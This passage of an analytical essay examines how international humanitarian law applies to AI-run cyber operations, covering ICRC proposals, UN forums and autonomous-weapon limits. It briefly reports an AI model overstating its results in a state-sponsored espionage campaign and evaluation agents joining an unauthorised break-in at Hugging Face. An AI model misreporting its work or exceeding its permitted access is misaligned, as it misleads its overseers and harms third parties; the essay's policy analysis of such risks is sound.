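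The EU said at the plenary that more than 100 states had published positions on international law in cyberspace, alone or through a regional body. That is a majority of UN members, but the African Union's common position accounts for roughly half of the total. A shared position usually commits its members to less detail than a national one.

A second process runs outside the UN. In September 2024, Brazil, China, France, Jordan, Kazakhstan and South Africa launched the Global IHL Initiative with the ICRC. Ghana, Luxembourg, Mexico and Switzerland co-chair one of its seven workstreams, which covers ICTs. The ICRC's *Upholding IHL protections against the risks of ICT activities in armed conflict* (2026) describes the workstream's agenda, which includes operations that disable systems without physical damage, the protection of civilian data and the military use of civilian systems. China's role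 as a founder suggests that it no longer objects to discussing IHL in this setting, but does not show which reading of the rules it accepts.

The workstream consulted more than 100 states and other participants. In July 2026 the ICRC said the ICT outcome document was still forthcoming and described it as guidance on carrying out existing obligations, so it would not create new ones. According to the ICRC's *More than 160 states developed practical steps to uphold humanity in war* (2026), the Initiative published practical guidance for states in early November, which presumably included the ICT document.

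### What the ICRC asked states to do next

The ICRC's working paper *Preventing ICT threats to civilian populations in times of armed conflict* (July 2026) sets out six priorities for the Global Mechanism, the last on AI. The first concerns operations that disable essential services. The ICRC has seen operations in recent conflicts cut off electricity for hundreds of thousands of people and disrupt transport, banking and water supplies. It wants states to reaffirm that IHL applies and to discuss in more depth how it limits operations that cause no physical damage.

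The second priority is protecting medical facilities and humanitarian organisations. In 2022, intruders gained access to personal data the ICRC held about missing people and their families, detainees and children separated from their parents. The ICRC also wants states to stop armed forces and groups from recruiting children online. A child with a smartphone can now take part in a cyber operation far from any fighting, and may not understand that they risk being arrested or attacked for it.

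The fourth priority concerns civilian hackers. Analysts have counted dozens of hacker groups taking part in wars between states since 2022, and some have directed operations at medical facilities and food producers. The ICRC wants states to reaffirm their duty to prevent and suppress violations of IHL by hackers on their territory. The fifth priority concerns technology companies that serve armed forces, whose staff and infrastructure may lose protection from attack. The ICRC repeats its advice to separate military from civilian systems where feasible.

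The ICRC asks states to reaffirm and then act on rules about hospitals, children and hackers that it treats as settled. On disabled systems, it asks mainly for more discussion, although it has held since 2019 that an operation designed to disable a system is an attack. This more modest request is probably realistic in a forum that works by consensus.

### How the UN forums have treated AI

States have mostly discussed AI in these forums as a threat, separately from the law. Their agreed conclusions of March 2021 do not mention AI. In the part of his summary on threats, Lauber recorded concern about increasing "automation and autonomy in ICT operations" and listed machine learning among the technologies that could create new vulnerabilities. The 13 states' 2024 working paper does not mention AI, even in its discussion of legal review.

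The 2024 Red Cross and Red Crescent resolution comes closest to linking AI with IHL. In its preamble, the participants expressed concern that AI could increase the scale and speed of malicious ICT activities and the harm they cause. But they did not connect that concern to any particular rule, and AI does not appear in the operative paragraphs.

In the second OEWG's final report, states noted that large language models had made malicious activity easier, including through AI-generated malware and deepfakes. They also called for the protection of AI systems and training data. Both points are in the chapter on threats, and the chapter on international law does not mention AI.

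The July 2026 plenary followed the same pattern. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026), a summary of the meeting, reports that delegations described AI as a force multiplier that automates the search for vulnerabilities, speeds up operations and helps less capable attackers. The statements on international law by Switzerland's group, the EU, the Pacific Islands Forum, South Korea and Israel did not mention AI, but the ICRC asked states to consider whether existing law provides enough protection against increasingly autonomous cyber tools.

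Some delegations also asked the Mechanism not to duplicate other UN work on AI. *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism* (Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, 2026) describes a separate UN process on military AI, which held its first informal exchange in June 2026. Dividing the work avoids repetition, but cyber operations run by AI could go unaddressed if delegates in each process expect the other to cover them.

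The Mechanism's first thematic group could take up the subject, because its remit covers emerging threats and the effects of new technology on critical infrastructure. Global Partners Digital (2026) dates the thematic groups' first meetings to 7–11 December. On 3 December the ICRC published *The protection of civilian critical infrastructure from ICT threats during armed conflict* (2026).

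## Whether the rules can be followed when AI runs the operation

The ICRC's November 2019 paper on cyber operations did not discuss AI. The ICRC's broader report from the same year, *International Humanitarian Law and the Challenges of Contemporary Armed Conflicts*, discussed it briefly. In that report, the ICRC warned that AI-enabled tools could search for vulnerabilities automatically, or defend a network and counter-attack at the same time, and so increase the speed, number and variety of attacks. It treated this as a development to watch, whereas it already wanted internationally agreed limits on autonomous weapon systems.

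The ICRC later began to ask whether the law on AI in cyber operations was sufficient. In its April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, it said that tools able to carry out harmful operations autonomously could increase the risk of indiscriminate attacks, incidental civilian harm and uncontrolled escalation. It urged states to apply existing law to these tools and to consider whether additional limits are needed.

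The ICRC put the same question to the Global Mechanism in July 2026. By then, some AI tools could perform complex tasks at every stage of an operation, from reconnaissance to causing the intended effect. The ICRC reported that states' cyber operators were integrating AI into their work, including in armed conflicts, and that civilian hackers were doing the same. It also worried that widely available tools with weak safeguards would reach people who do not know the law or ignore it.

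The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* (2026) on military AI, published in June 2026, lists cyber operations, autonomous weapons and systems that support military decisions as three uses of particular concern. In October, the ICRC published separate *Frequently asked questions* (2026) on AI and cyber operations. ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric told the Security Council on 24 November, in *No weapon, technology or method of war* (2026), that none of these should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control.

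The ICRC has consistently held that IHL applies to AI, and this is easy to defend. If the established rules cover all kinds of weapons, as the ICJ held in 1996, they cover malware whether a person or an AI model operates it. Compliance is harder because IHL places its duties on people. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, for example, addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". When people launch an AI agent, a program that chooses its own steps towards a goal, the duties remain theirs rather than the agent's, and they can fulfil them only if they know enough about what the agent will do.

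### AI-run intrusions so far

The ICRC named no particular operation when it reported that states were using AI in armed conflict. Two well-documented cases happened outside one.

Anthropic (2025) reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state used the company's model Claude against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign. The model sometimes overstated its results, for example by reporting passwords that did not work. In espionage, a false report mostly wastes time, but an army that relied on one about which servers were military could attack civilian servers by mistake.

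METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation had joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026). Commanders who use such agents in war will need good reason to believe that the agents will stay within their orders.

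### The duty to judge every strike in advance

The ICRC has worked out the legal problem most fully for physical weapons. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The system strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general target profile, such as the shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle. The definition doesn't require AI and includes landmines.

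People who activate such a weapon do not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where, and no human will decide on the individual targets later. The ICRC therefore holds that, before activation, they must judge whether every strike that could follow would be lawful, across the whole area and time in which the weapon is active. They must also allow for reasonably foreseeable changes in circumstances.

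When AI runs an operation, the rules can be followed only if the range of possible outcomes is small. The ICRC compares a weapon triggered by the signature of a type of enemy submarine with one that looks for utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over. A merchant ship is unlikely to trigger the first weapon, but the second could easily strike similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people, as well as those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. All other autonomous weapons would have to meet several limits:

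- They could strike only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and military radars.
- They could operate only where no civilians or civilian objects are present.
- States would restrict how long they operate, over what area and how many times they can strike.
- A person would have to be able to supervise them and switch them off in time, as far as feasible. Where this is not feasible, the weapon would need a mechanism to destroy or neutralise itself.

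It is unclear whether a hacking agent is an autonomous weapon in this sense. The ICRC's paper does not apply the definition to cyber tools, and the ICRC lists AI in cyber operations as a separate concern in its 2025 submission and its June 2026 answers. The definition refers to applying force and to sensors that measure things like heat, movement or sound. An agent that scans a network and shuts down every machine matching a description does something similar, but whether this counts as force depends on how the dispute about disabled systems is resolved.

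The ICRC also excludes weapons that are autonomous only in functions such as navigation. An agent sent to disable one named database, but free to find its own way there, looks more like a missile that steers itself to a chosen target than like a mine. Unlike a missile, though, which does not usually damage anything on the way, the agent may have to alter or disable other people's computers to reach the database.

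The duty to judge possible outcomes in advance should therefore cover such agents even if the definition does not, at least when the operation is an attack. The duty comes from the general rules on attacks, which bind planners whatever weapon they use. Applying it to these agents is an inference from the ICRC's reasoning about physical weapons.

### Preset targets and self-chosen routes

Cyber tools have acted without real-time human control for years. Stuxnet, which sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in about 2009, spread by itself and reached many computers outside the plant, where it did little harm. It interfered with equipment only where it found particular Siemens industrial software, and its makers had set it to stop working in June 2012. The operation did not take place during an armed conflict, but if it had, these limits would have done much to satisfy the rules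 on distinction and precautions.

In 2017, when Russia and Ukraine were already in conflict, NotPetya entered Ukraine through an accounting software update and then spread to many other countries. Its makers did not include a comparable check on whose machines it damaged.

Neither program used AI. Stuxnet's makers had decided in advance what it could damage, which is what matters legally, and an AI agent's users may or may not do the same.

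Suppose the attackers in the data-centre example give an agent a single instruction, to take the army's supply database offline. The agent might log in as a supply clerk and lock the database. It might instead go through the hospital's booking system, if the two share a network, and damage that system. Or it might take over the software that manages all 500 servers and shut them all down. Each route achieves the goal, but the planners' estimate of a six-hour outage applies only to the route they had in mind.

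To pass the ICRC's test, the planners would have to consider all of these routes before launch and rule out any that would be unlawful. They could confine the agent to the 20 servers, block its access to the hospital's systems and the management software, and set a time for it to stop. They could also require a person to approve the final step, although approval does little good if that person has ten seconds to decide and only the agent's report to rely on. If these limits held, the agent, like Stuxnet, could choose how to move but not what to damage.

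Live supervision may matter less if the target is on a military network with no connection to civilian systems and people have confirmed it beforehand. A shared data centre is a much harder case because many of the possible mistakes would affect civilians.

### Distinction, proportionality, precautions and legal review

If states applied the ICRC's proposed limit on targets to cyber operations, distinction would become very strict. Unlike a tank, which is military by nature, a server in a commercial data centre becomes a military objective only through its use, and may stop being one when the army moves its files. An agent under that limit therefore could not attack the 20 servers, even though a human operator lawfully could. It would make more sense to require people to confirm the agent's targets and keep the list up to date. But in a cloud that moves data between machines, an agent that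 checks what a server holds before acting could be more accurate than a day-old list.

Predictability is a more serious problem. The ICRC argues that using a weapon whose output the user cannot understand, predict or explain amounts to firing blind. It also considers a weapon likely to be indiscriminate by nature if machine learning can change how it functions during an attack. Today's AI agents run on models built with machine learning, and even the developers cannot fully explain why a model takes a particular step.

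The rule on indiscriminate weapons requires that a party be able to direct a weapon at a specific military objective and limit its effects, but not that anyone can explain how the weapon works. Thousands of test runs might show that an AI agent reliably stays on the permitted servers, even if nobody can explain each move. However, tests predict an agent's behaviour less well in war than in peacetime. The ICRC points out that an enemy will try to deceive or tamper with the system, and the attackers will rarely have an exact copy of the enemy's network to practise on.

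The forecasts behind a proportionality assessment can go out of date while an agent is working. If the agent spends three weeks looking for a way in, the offensive that made the database valuable may be over, or the hospital may have started using its booking system to assign emergency beds. A short time limit would reduce this risk.

The ICRC's demand that "any and all possible strikes" be lawful seems to go further than the treaty rule, which concerns the harm an attack "may be expected" to cause. An agent with thousands of possible routes will almost always have some remote chance of causing a disaster, as will a human team. The ICRC also refers to reasonably foreseeable changes and harm, which is the more workable standard.

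The duty to take precautions includes cancelling or suspending an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive. An AI agent may work too fast for anyone to do this, or lose contact with its operators once inside an isolated network. An automatic shutdown does not by itself fulfil the duty. The ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon cannot justify skipping a precaution that would have been feasible with another weapon. Attackers may therefore have to use a slower tool that a person controls.

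This reasoning is especially relevant to the automatic counter-attacks that the ICRC mentioned in 2019. A defensive agent might disable whatever machine an intrusion comes from. If the intruders are working through a hospital's computers, the agent will shut those computers down before anyone has checked.

Legal review should catch some of these problems before an army uses a tool. In 2019 the ICRC said reviews should cover software, including cyber capabilities meant for use in hostilities. Its 2025 submission extended this to AI systems that support military decisions and enable cyber operations. Reviewers have to be able to anticipate how a weapon will behave in normal use, and they have to review it again whenever a change alters its function or effects.

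That is manageable for a missile, which may change only a few times while in service. Developers update AI models much more often, and the same model can behave differently when users give it new instructions or tools. An army might never finish reviewing every change, but if it reviewed only the first version, it would soon be using a system that no one had reviewed. Reviewers could partly solve this by concentrating on the limits around the agent, such as its list of permitted targets, which need not change with every update. They would still have to test whether each new version stays within those limits.

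### Whether states need new limits

People who think existing law is sufficient can cite some of the ICRC's own arguments. In 2019 the ICRC wrote that a weapon would be unlawful if it selected and attacked targets without supervision, predictability or limits in time and space. Supporters of this view can argue that IHL already forbids attacks with an agent that nobody can control, and that a new treaty would only repeat the prohibition.

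AI might also make operations more selective. IBM researchers have built DeepLocker, experimental malware that uses AI to stay inactive until it recognises its intended target, for example by face, voice or location. Other agents could trace which civilian services depend on a server, or check for a digital emblem before acting. The ICRC accepts part of this argument, saying in its 2025 submission that AI tools could help military planners find out where civilians are and choose means of attack that cause less harm. Because attackers must take all feasible precautions, an army that had such a tool might be required to use it.

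The argument is stronger for AI that informs planners than for AI that acts alone. Better targeting protects civilians only if armies use it for that purpose. DeepLocker's ability to recognise one person, for example, would work equally well against a general and a journalist. Armies may also carry out more operations if each one is cheaper.

The ICRC argues for new rules on autonomous weapons partly because states disagree about what existing law requires, and agreed limits would give developers and users more certainty. The ICRC also cites the ban on blinding laser weapons, which states adopted before any army had used them on the battlefield. That precedent does not fit cyber operations well, because a blinding laser is a distinct device, while the model behind a hacking agent may also write ordinary software. Armed forces are also already using AI in cyber operations, according to the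 ICRC. States would probably agree more easily on limits on use, such as requiring human approval before an agent disables anything, than on a ban on a type of program. But outsiders would struggle to check whether an army followed those limits.

Progress has been slow even for physical weapons. In *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* (June 2026), the ICRC urged states to start negotiating a new protocol at the November review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva. The conference instead gave experts two years to draw up rules and left open whether they would be legally binding, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia had also resisted binding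 rules. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. Even a binding text might not cover AI agents in cyber operations unless the experts write it to include them.
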